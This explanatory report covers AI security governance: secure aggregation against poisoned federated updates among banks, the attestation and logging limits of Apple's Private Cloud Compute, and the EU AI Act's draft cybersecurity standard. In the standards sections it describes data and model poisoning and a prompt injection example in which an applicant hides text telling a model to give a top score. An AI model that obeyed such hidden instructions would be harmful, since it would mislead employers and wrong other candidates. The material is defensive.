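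The standards don't tell the banks when to use which mechanism. A team could follow ISO/IEC 4922 exactly, add up 13 updates in perfect secrecy and still produce a poisoned model, because addition was the wrong calculation. The banks also have to decide how many of them might collude, whether they trust Swift to follow the protocol, and whether a leaked update would be worse than a missed fraud. These questions belong in a risk assessment, but no single bank can answer them for the group, since each bank's management system covers only that bank. The controls on dividing responsibilities in ISO/IEC 42001 (A.10) are a natural place to record who decides.

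Suppose the 13 banks choose secure aggregation with proofs. Their system requirement could be that the server shall add an update to the total only if the update comes with a valid proof that its length is at most *B*, and that only the sending bank shall be able to read the update. Testers can check the first part by submitting an update slightly longer than *B*. For the second part, the banks would need experts to review the protocol and the software, because one failed attempt to read an update is little evidence that nobody can.

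The banks would also need to test the trained model. In a trial on artificial data, one simulated bank could try for 50 rounds to make the model miss payments to 200 chosen accounts, including some payments of a rare kind. The banks would then compare how many of those payments the model misses with how many are missed by a model trained without the attacker. If the difference exceeds a limit they set beforehand, they would refuse to release the model trained with the attacker.

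As a less demanding check, each bank can also test every new version of the shared model on its own recent fraud cases before using it. This reveals nothing to the other banks and should catch a model that has become worse in general. It won't catch a model that someone has trained to ignore a kind of fraud the bank hasn't yet seen.

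## Private cloud processing and the duty to keep records: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Swift's design for the banks relies on trusted hardware to hide data from whoever runs the server, and Apple applies the same idea to requests from phones and computers. When a task is too demanding for the device, Apple Intelligence sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), servers that Apple designed in 2024 to keep no user data and give staff no access to it. This protects privacy, but a company may need records to investigate a wrong answer months later, and the law requires them for some uses of AI.

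### How a request reaches the server

End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading its customers' messages. An AI service can't work this way, because the model needs the unencrypted text. The provider can promise not to store the text, but Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that a system may still log thousands of requests while engineers are fixing a fault.

Apple therefore has the user's device check each server before it sends anything. Based on Apple's description and the analysis by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through these steps:

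1. The device proves to Apple that it may use the service and receives anonymous tokens. Apple signs them without seeing their serial numbers, so it can later recognise a valid token but not tell whose it is.
2. The device asks for available servers. Apple's system offers a few that are ready, without knowing who is asking.
3. Each server provides an attestation, a statement signed with a key in its security chip. The attestation contains "measurements" of the server's software, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code.
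4. The device checks the server's certificate and compares the measurements with a public log of approved software. If they don't match, it sends nothing to that server.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address from Apple but can't read the text.
6. The server decrypts the request, returns an answer and deletes both.

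The servers have no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging. Only metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave the servers. Each server also encrypts its disk with a new random key at every restart, which makes any data left from before the restart unreadable.

Apple spreads requests across many servers so that attackers who break into a few can't target a particular politician or company. Some requests could still leak. If attackers controlled five of 10,000 servers and each request went to one server at random, a person who made 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, would have an average of three or four a year reach the attackers.

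### What outsiders can verify

Apple can add releases to the public log but can't remove or change one without detection. It promises to publish each release within 90 days. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download the software and run it on their own Macs. Apple also publishes the source code of some parts, including the program that filters what servers may log, and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

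Because devices accept only software in the log, Apple can't run a special version for one customer without leaving evidence. But with a delay of up to 90 days, a harmful release could handle requests for weeks before any outsider examined it.

Most of what Apple publishes is also compiled code, which is hard for people to read. Researchers can confirm that a running program was built from readable source code if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC has no reproducible builds. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of 115 trusted-hardware projects, found that few comparable systems have them.

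Dittmar and colleagues also tested the live service. They were able to use some "one-time" tokens between two and five times, and they found that the servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. Neither fault let them read anyone's requests, but the second shows that the published code does not fully match what the servers do. The tests also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests, which supports one of Apple's main claims.

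A researcher at the security company Sentry used Apple's own test tools to find a more serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker could have redirected a server's operating records to another machine. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network and might have obtained sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000. The case supports Apple's decision to let outsiders inspect the software, but it also shows that approved software can be unsafe and that even a restricted channel for logs can leak data.

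### What users still have to trust

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show everything the program might do. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues that an approved program could use the requests it decrypts to calculate a training update for a model. Reproducible builds wouldn't rule this out, because reviewers would still have to analyse the model's parameters, the configuration and every outgoing connection. The argument concerns how much an outsider can prove, and is not evidence that Apple trains on PCC requests.

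Users also have to trust the Apple software on their own device, since it carries out the checks. They rely on the relay company not to share internet addresses with Apple, and on Apple to certify only genuine servers. Apple takes detailed images of server components during manufacturing, has several teams check each machine before it enters service, and has commissioned an independent audit of this process. A good audit result is evidence about how Apple prepares its servers, not about whether the AI gives correct answers.

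### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the trusted hardware in Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from the traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker needs physical access to the machine. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* names two earlier attacks, WireTap and BatteringRAM, that targeted an older type of memory.

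The keys at risk include those that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the user's device would then encrypt its data to that machine.

Intel and AMD both published advisories. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. That is a fair account of the product's limits, but many customers buy trusted hardware so that they don't have to trust the data centre, whose staff have physical access to it. Those customers still depend on locks, cameras and staff vetting, which they can cover with the physical controls in ISO/IEC 27001.

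The researchers attacked Intel and AMD machines, so their results don't transfer directly to PCC servers with Apple's own chips. But in June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additional protections. Apple keeps a tamper-evident register of every Google machine in the service, and attestation for the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors. An attacker with one stolen Intel key should therefore not be able to defeat these protections.

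Apple soon had a practical reason for that caution. In August, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed flaws in Intel's firmware that could let someone controlling the host machine bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports another weakness. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. The protocol verifies the software but not which machine is at the other end, so a buyer should ask what software the provider's machines run and how the provider identifies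 each machine.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar service in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes attested servers, anonymous tokens, a relay run by another company and no administrative access to user data. By default, no data may leave through logs or crash dumps (copies of a program's memory that computers often save after a failure).

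At launch, outsiders could verify less about Google's system than they can about PCC. Google published fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger, but it checked attestations against its own internal reference values and left outside inspection of that evidence for later. A fingerprint can show that a program has changed but doesn't reveal what the program does. Google also gave auditors access to the programs and source code. NCC Group (2025) examined several areas, including crash dumps and outgoing connections. Google said it had fixed some of the problems NCC Group reported and was working on others.

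*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, September 2026) reports that Google intends to store memories on its servers so that an assistant can continue across devices. Users might welcome that, but Google would then hold personal data after a request ends, so it would need rules on retention, access and deletion that a service without memory can largely avoid.

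### Where the duty to keep records comes in

Apple's design post says that user data "must not be retained, including via logging or for debugging" once the server has answered. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, has a control on recording event logs (A.6.2.8). The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that record events automatically, and organisations that use those systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Security teams also need records to find out what an attacker took. But the GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and a related principle limits how long the company can keep that data.

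For most of what PCC does, this conflict is small. Summarising an email is not normally a high-risk use, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can decide that a few records are enough. The conflict is serious if an employer uses a similar service to rank job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence too, so deleting everything immediately would protect the applicant's privacy but weaken their other rights.

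PCC leaves few records to investigate. Apple may keep the approximate size of a request and its answer, the feature used and the time taken, but not the content or a link to the user's account. Users can also turn on a report on their own device. On a Mac, they can choose whether it covers the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, and they can export it. An employer that noticed a problem after two weeks would therefore have no report of it unless someone had exported one in time. Meeting a six-month duty to keep records this way would take about 26 weekly exports.

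A provider that can't read requests may also fail to notice that its model makes the same mistake for thousands of customers. Apple and Google both use aggregate statistics for some of this monitoring, with techniques that hide individuals. These statistics can reveal a common fault, but not why one applicant received a low score.

The AI Act doesn't require every company involved to keep a full copy of every request. A server can delete the text of a request while another part of the system logs what happened. The provider of a high-risk system has to design this logging, because the deployer can only keep logs that the system generates.

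### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The first step is to log events rather than content. The employer records when a recruiter asked for a score, which application and model version were involved, and what the recruiter decided. These records are still personal data, and careless ones can reveal the content. If the log contains a fingerprint of each answer, and every answer is a score from 1 to 100, anyone who can read the log can calculate all 100 fingerprints and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, provided the employer stores the key separately from the log. In a few cases the law requires content. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act's minimum log includes the input data that led to a match.

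The employer can also keep the logs itself, so that the provider's servers still keep no text. This limits who holds the data without reducing the amount. The software vendor Union.ai, for example, keeps its monitoring metrics on the customer's infrastructure, but its *Logging and audit* documentation says that nothing filters or redacts the content of log lines. An employer that holds the only copy could also delete an embarrassing entry. To make such deletions detectable, each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, and the employer can send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every day. The auditor learns nothing about the applicants but can detect later changes to the log.

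If the employer needs the text itself, it can encrypt the text and split the key among several people. Suppose the key is 7 and the employer randomly picks a step of 3. It gives the security manager 10, the data protection officer 13 and the works council 16. Any two of them can work out that the numbers rise by 3 each time and started at 7. One person alone can't, because a single number fits every possible key. As with the banks' masks, real systems use huge numbers that wrap around. If two people lose their numbers, nobody can read the records, so the employer needs a secure way to replace a lost number before a second one is lost.

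Each kind of record also needs its own retention period. The six-month minimum applies to the logs the AI Act requires, not to every prompt. The employer can encrypt the text with a new key each month and destroy each key when the retention period ends, which makes the text unreadable in backups as well. If someone complains before then, the key holders can copy the relevant request and keep it until the case is over.

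### One request, field by field

Suppose a recruiter asks such a service to score one application. The employer, the service and the periods in the table are invented. The employer usually decides within a month and accepts complaints for three months after that, so it keeps the text for at least four months. It keeps the event log for seven months, one month longer than the legal minimum.

| Field | Where | How long | Who can read it |
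|---|---|---|---|
| Time, request number and recruiter's account | Employer's log | Seven months | Security team |
| Application's reference number, score and recruiter's decision | Employer's log | Seven months | Recruitment manager and data protection officer |
| Model version and result of the attestation check | Employer's log | Seven months | Security team and auditors |
| Text of the request and answer | Employer's encrypted store | Four to five months | Any two of the three key holders, together |
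| Text on the provider's server | Memory only | Until the server returns the answer | No member of staff |
| Rounded size, duration and error code | Provider's log | 30 days | Provider's engineers |
| Internet address | Relay company's log | One day | Relay company's engineers, who can't read the text |

If an applicant complains after six months, the employer can still show the score, the model version and the recruiter's decision, but not the model's exact answer. It could rerun the application if the provider still offers that version, although a language model may answer differently the second time. An employer in a country that allows more time for discrimination claims should therefore keep the encrypted text longer.

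The employer can write two system requirements from the table: the provider's servers shall release nothing except the encrypted answer and the three listed measures, and the employer's software shall save its own fields before it displays a score. To test the first requirement, engineers submit an invented application containing an unusual phrase, crash a test server, and search the logs and crash files for the phrase. They also need to review the rules on outgoing data, because a search won't find text that the software has encrypted or encoded.

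For the second, the employer gives an investigator the reference number of a request from three months ago. The investigator has to recover the score, the model version and, with the help of two key holders, the text. One key holder then tries to open the same text alone, and the test passes only if that attempt fails.

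## The EU AI Act's own cybersecurity standard: why meeting ISO standards is not enough in law

The service that scores job applications in the last example would be a high-risk AI system under EU law, so its provider would have to meet the AI Act's security requirements. ISO certificates could help the provider do this, but they don't create a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, a system that follows certain European standards is taken to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC are writing a standard for this purpose, prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft), on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

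DIN published the German edition of the draft, prEN 18282, for public enquiry on 15 May 2026. The draft still had no legal effect on 19 October, when the European Commission announced that a different standard was the first to gain legal effect under the AI Act. That could change quickly. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the AI Act standards by the end of 2026 and allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. prEN 18282 is probably one of the six, so a provider should check its status before relying on the May text.

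### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, its outputs or its performance. The provider's technical measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the training data
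- model poisoning, which corrupts a pre-trained component
- inputs designed to make the model go wrong, known as adversarial examples or model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The article contains no test or figure, so a provider can't easily tell from the law alone when it has done enough.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting CVs, credit scoring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery. An assistant that summarises meeting notes is normally not high-risk, even if it runs on the same model as a system that screens CVs.

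The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The part of that package that amends the AI Act is now law, while the part on the GDPR is still under negotiation. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives this date for an assessment that certain deployers must carry out, which the Commission's proposal postponed together with the security requirements. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the proposal set a date of 2 August 2028.

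### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard. For the AI Act it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
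2. A committee drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21).
3. The Commission checks the result against the law and its request.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

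A provider may comply without following the standard, and an authority can still show that a system falls short despite the presumption. The presumption mainly affects who has to prove what. If an authority doubts the recruitment provider's defences against poisoning, the provider can point to the relevant clause and its own test results if it followed a cited standard. Otherwise, it has to argue from the general wording of Article 15(5) that its measures were appropriate.

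Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own conformity. Smith (2025), in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that outside assessment applies to biometric systems, and that even their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. A company can therefore pay an independent auditor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and gain no presumption of conformity, while a competitor that checks itself against a cited European standard does gain one. A customer may reasonably want both, because the presumption covers the Act's requirements and the certificate involves an independent audit.

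The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards helps explain why ISO's management standards fit this process badly. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 let each organisation set its own risk criteria and choose its own controls, so two companies with identical products can reach different results and both conform.

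### What the draft contains

The enquiry draft of prEN 18282 runs to about 55 pages. A provider begins by analysing its system, and the results feed into the wider risk management that the Act requires. Suppose the recruitment provider works through these clauses (the details are invented):

- **Circumstances (clause 6).** Employers upload applications from the public, and the service scores them. The assets include the model, the past hiring decisions it learned from and the scores. A binding annex covers AI-specific assets.
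- **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The model reads everything in an application, including text too small or too pale for a recruiter to notice.
- **Threats (clause 8).** An applicant hides a sentence telling the model to give a top score.
- **Risks (clause 9).** An unsuitable person gets an interview and a better candidate doesn't. The provider decides whether that risk is relevant and whether to accept it.

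Clause 10, the longest at about 12 pages, covers the measures. It follows the Act's list closely, with 25 headings, one for each of the five kinds of measure under each of the five attacks or weaknesses. The next table uses the draft's headings for data poisoning, with invented examples.

| Heading | What the recruitment provider could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train only on hiring records from employers it has verified |
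| Detect | Search the records for odd phrases that appear only in successful applications |
| Respond | Withdraw the affected model and return to the previous version |
| Resolve | Remove the planted records and retrain |
| Control | Have a recruiter read low-scoring applications, so that a corrupted score can't exclude anyone by itself |

In ISO/IEC 27001, all five rows would be "controls". The draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST also published, uses the word only for measures that limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack. A provider that copied its Statement of Applicability under the "control" heading would misplace many of the entries.

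Prompt injection gets much less space. A single clause, 10.6, covers threats to generative AI. It takes up less than a page of the German edition and has no separate headings for prevention, detection and the rest. The draft defines the attack and distinguishes instructions that a user types from those hidden in a document or web page. The hidden sentence in the job application and the email in EchoLeak are both of the second kind.

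The fuller clause on data poisoning may help, because the draft's definition of poisoning includes data that a system uses or retrieves while running. An email planted for an assistant to find could therefore count as both poisoning and prompt injection, so a provider would do well to work through both clauses.

Nannini and colleagues, working from the January 2026 drafts, expected the standard to cover AI agents' privileges. The May contents list has no heading on privileges, so the standard may cover them only in other clauses or the annex of examples.

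**Testing and documentation.** Clause 11 covers when to test during the life cycle, separate tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and exploitation of the model, and red-team exercises, in which testers behave like real attackers. It ends with acceptance criteria. For example, the recruitment provider might decide that hidden text may raise a score by more than five points in at most 1% of applications. It then adds hidden text to 500 invented applications. If only one score rises by more than five points, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Two such rises are too many for that level of confidence, even though the measured rate is only 0.4%.

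The result also depends on what the testers know, which the draft covers under its own heading. A tester with a copy of the model can search systematically for the most effective wording, and will probably find more failures than one who can only submit applications, look at the scores and guess which wording works.

Clause 12 requires records of each step from the circumstances to the tests. It also covers the instructions for use, the part of this work a deployer is most likely to see.

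According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But its introduction lets a provider replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another, if it justifies the change in its technical documentation. This is sensible for defences that work only on some models. However, it leaves the first judgement to the provider, which would save money by calling a technique unattainable. That is in tension with the Commission's criterion on arbitrary choices.

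Annex B of the draft standard, prEN 18282, is a single page of recommended organisational controls covering an AI management system, good software engineering, and attention to AI in the information security management system. ISO's management standards cover these subjects. The draft excludes ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and passwords, from its scope but states that it remains necessary. A provider with a working ISO/IEC 27001 system therefore has a good start on the ordinary cybersecurity that the draft omits.

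### How it compares with ISO/IEC 27090

The two texts cover many of the same attacks, and prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The table matches their main subjects by title and definition, so it is only a rough guide to how their provisions correspond.

| ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data poisoning (10.1) and model poisoning (10.2) | Closely, though the European draft separates data from pre-trained components |
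| Evasion | Adversarial attacks or model evasion (10.3) | Closely |
| Membership inference, model inversion and model theft | Confidentiality attacks (10.4) | One heading for all three |
| Prompt injection | Generative AI (10.6) | Much shorter |
| Output injection | No heading of its own | Unclear |
| No counterpart among the main threats | Model flaws (10.5) | The Act names these, so the draft has to cover them |

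Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, the European draft sets requirements. They are mainly for providers of high-risk systems, although others may use the draft. A provider can use 27090 to find threats and possible defences, and Nannini and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. But even following 27090 in full gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, because it is only guidance and the Official Journal doesn't cite it.

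A requirements standard from ISO wouldn't solve this by itself either, as the history of ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this, even though it is a requirements standard. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard's management system and the one Article 17 requires, both in their purpose and in the understanding of risk. CEN has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but a European standard gains legal effect only when it is cited in the Official Journal.

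According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people outside it. The recruitment provider, for example, could be sued by rejected applicants. It can buy insurance, accept the remaining cost and record the decision. But the insurance does not help an applicant who lost a job because of a faulty score, and the Act still requires the provider to deal with that harm.

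This contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, which covers harm to people outside the organisation. The more convincing objection is that the organisation decides how much of that harm to accept. Smith, who also co-wrote the paper by Nannini and colleagues, adds that a harmonised standard may not let a provider make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting from a list of controls.

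JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286, in which "quality" means compliance with the Act. Smith's summary of the enquiry draft lists controls on design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents to authorities. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The project took two years from its approval, compared with more than three for ISO/IEC 42001.

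A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 could probably keep its document control and internal audits, and add what the Act specifically requires, such as incident reporting. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 had notes for such companies, as well as annexes relating it to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality standard.

The presumption from EN 18286 covers Article 17 but not Article 15(5). The enquiry draft required the provider to identify every essential requirement that applies to each system and choose a way of meeting it. For cybersecurity, prEN 18282 is meant to be one such way. Until the Official Journal cites prEN 18282, the recruitment provider can have a quality system that the law presumes adequate and still have to prove that its security measures are adequate. The Commission could fill such a gap with its own "common specifications", but said in February 2026 that it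 had no plans to write any and might issue guidance instead.

### ETSI's standard and the Cyber Resilience Act

ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has a separate standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI, EN 304 223. The Commission's request for AI Act standards went only to CEN and CENELEC, so EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5). A buyer can still name it in a contract.

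The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, from door locks to operating systems. As adopted in 2024, it applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the new date for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced that the first standard for this law came out on 18 November 2026. That standard sets general principles for a product's whole life, and more than 30 others are due to follow, many for particular types of product.

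Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that is also a product under that Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer still has to deal with poisoning and evasion, because following general principles for routers and password managers won't demonstrate that level of protection. If employers use the recruitment service only through a website, it is probably not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. That Act covers remote processing where it supports a product's function, such as storing recordings from a connected camera.

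These product standards can also fail to cover AI agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, ETSI excluded browsers with built-in AI agents from its draft standard for browsers.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no published mapping that joined ISO/IEC 27090, EN 304 223 and prEN 18282. The enquiry draft of prEN 18282 came out a month later, and its contents suggest that the finding still holds for that text. One annex relates the draft to the AI Act, and another covers other related standards, but no annex appears to compare the draft with ISO/IEC 27090 or EN 304 223 provision by provision. The annex on related standards is one page long, which is too short for such a comparison. EN 18286 shows that JTC 21 can provide this kind of mapping.

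A provider that sells in and outside the EU therefore has to make its own comparison, which no authority will have confirmed. It can reuse the work if it keeps the evidence separate from the standards. A single test of how the model handles hidden text can support the provider's use of all three standards, as long as the testers record what they did and found.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

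Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that cited standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, and that the public should therefore know who writes them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also objected that a few large companies dominate the work.

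The European Commission had answered some of these points earlier in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which cited transparency as a principle in the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC. Under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. But it argued that the Court's ruling on access to standards doesn't extend to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect before citation. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its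 own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems and know the technology.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They said they had also gone beyond their usual practice with a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness.

The evidence for and against the claim that industry dominates JTC 21 is poor. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders can't check the results, which are on an internal platform, and an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The membership list gives no professional affiliations. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade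 Union Confederation (ETUC), reports about 200 registered participants at a November 2025 meeting, including consumer, union and small-business groups. Attendance doesn't show who drafts the text, though the small-business group leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The Commission and the standards bodies made their arguments in February, so those arguments don't respond to her suggestions.

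The Commission's commercial argument is stronger for withholding drafts than for withholding names. A free draft might reduce sales of the finished standard, but a list of experts' employers would hardly do so. Its legal argument is also less certain than it sounds. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Public minutes would also be useful to companies that have to follow prEN 18282, because they could show, for example, why the drafters gave generative AI less than a page.

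### What a deployer has to do

Article 15(5), EN 18286 and prEN 18282 mainly concern the provider. An employer that buys the recruitment service is a deployer, which has fewer duties under Article 26. It has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure the data it enters suit the purpose. It also has to monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the logs it controls, and tell workers and job applicants that it uses the system.

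Some deployers must also assess how an AI system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It normally doesn't cover a private employer that uses AI to screen applicants. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. According to Uuk, these deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to an authority.

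Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider without intending to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a manager who starts ranking job applicants with a general office assistant may have changed its purpose in this way. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties, including making a model it has never seen resistant to poisoning. The ISO/IEC 42001 controls on approving new uses and keeping to the intended purpose are a good defence against becoming a provider by accident, but the standard can't help a provider meet those duties.

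Before buying, the employer should ask which standards and editions the provider applied, and whether the Official Journal had cited them. If the provider used prEN 18282, the employer should also ask where and why it replaced a technique with an alternative. If the provider claims to be "compliant with ISO/IEC 27090 and therefore with the AI Act", the employer has reason to look elsewhere or question the provider much more closely.

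The employer then has to turn the instructions for use into requirements for its own systems. Suppose the instructions require applications to arrive through the provider's upload form, which removes hidden text. The employer could require its recruitment software to send an application for scoring only if it came through that form. To test this, staff submit the same invented application through the form, by email, through a recruitment agency and through the software's bulk import. The test passes only if the software sends the first one for scoring and refuses the other three.

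## One hospital system, one list of requirements: how the mapping is done

An organisation that buys an AI system usually has to deal with many laws and standards, and its own rules may already cover part of each. The hospital in this section and its figures are invented. It is in the EU, holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and receives about 2,000 referral letters a week from family doctors. It wants to buy a language model that runs on the supplier's servers, summarises each letter and suggests a priority of routine, soon or urgent. The hospital already has security and privacy requirements for all software that handles patient records. To find out what it has to add, it makes a mapping, which is a table that relates the provisions of one text to those of another.

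### What a row can mean

Many mappings pair provisions without explaining how they are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a more precise method. NIST uses it for its own security and privacy publications, and others can use it to compare any two texts. NIST calls a plain list of related pairs a crosswalk. In a "set theory" mapping, the mapper also chooses one of five relations for each pair. The examples below are invented.

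| Existing requirement compared with the new provision | Example | Work left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both limit access to referral letters to authorised staff | None |
| Superset: it contains the new provision and more | The hospital logs every opening and every change of a record; the provision covers changes only | None |
| Subset: it is only part of the new provision | The hospital logs who opened a letter; the provision also covers which model summarised it | Log the model |
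| Intersects: each contains something the other lacks | The hospital checks attachments for viruses; the provision covers viruses and hostile instructions, but only in letters | Check letters for both |
| No relationship | The hospital encrypts its laptops; the provision limits wrong urgency ratings | All of it |

The direction of the comparison matters because a hospital that confuses "subset" with "superset" will think it has finished when it still has work to do.

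The mapper also records whether the comparison is based on the provisions' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues compare two provisions, from different NIST frameworks, that are almost identical except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The provisions only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both frameworks use these words for the same people.

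ISO/IEC 42001 defines "risk" as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the hospital's patient safety team uses the word to mean the likelihood and severity of harm. Two provisions that require a "risk assessment" can therefore have identical wording but require different work. A note in clause 6.1.1 allows an organisation to use its own sector's definition, so the hospital should agree on one before it starts mapping. For most rows, it should then compare results, because it wants to know what staff and software would have to do differently.

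NIST has a second set of relations for provisions of different kinds. One provision can be an example of how to achieve another, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. This set also includes "contrary", for provisions that contradict each other. None of the five set theory relations covers this case, so a mapper who uses only those might record a contradiction as a harmless overlap.

Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to write down their purpose, users and level of detail before they start, and to record only the strongest direct relationships. The 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and the 38 in ISO/IEC 42001 form 3,534 pairs, which would take almost 120 hours to compare at two minutes a pair, and most would be unrelated. For each new provision, the hospital can instead look for the few existing requirements that might cover it. Colleagues should review a sample of rows before the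 team completes the rest.

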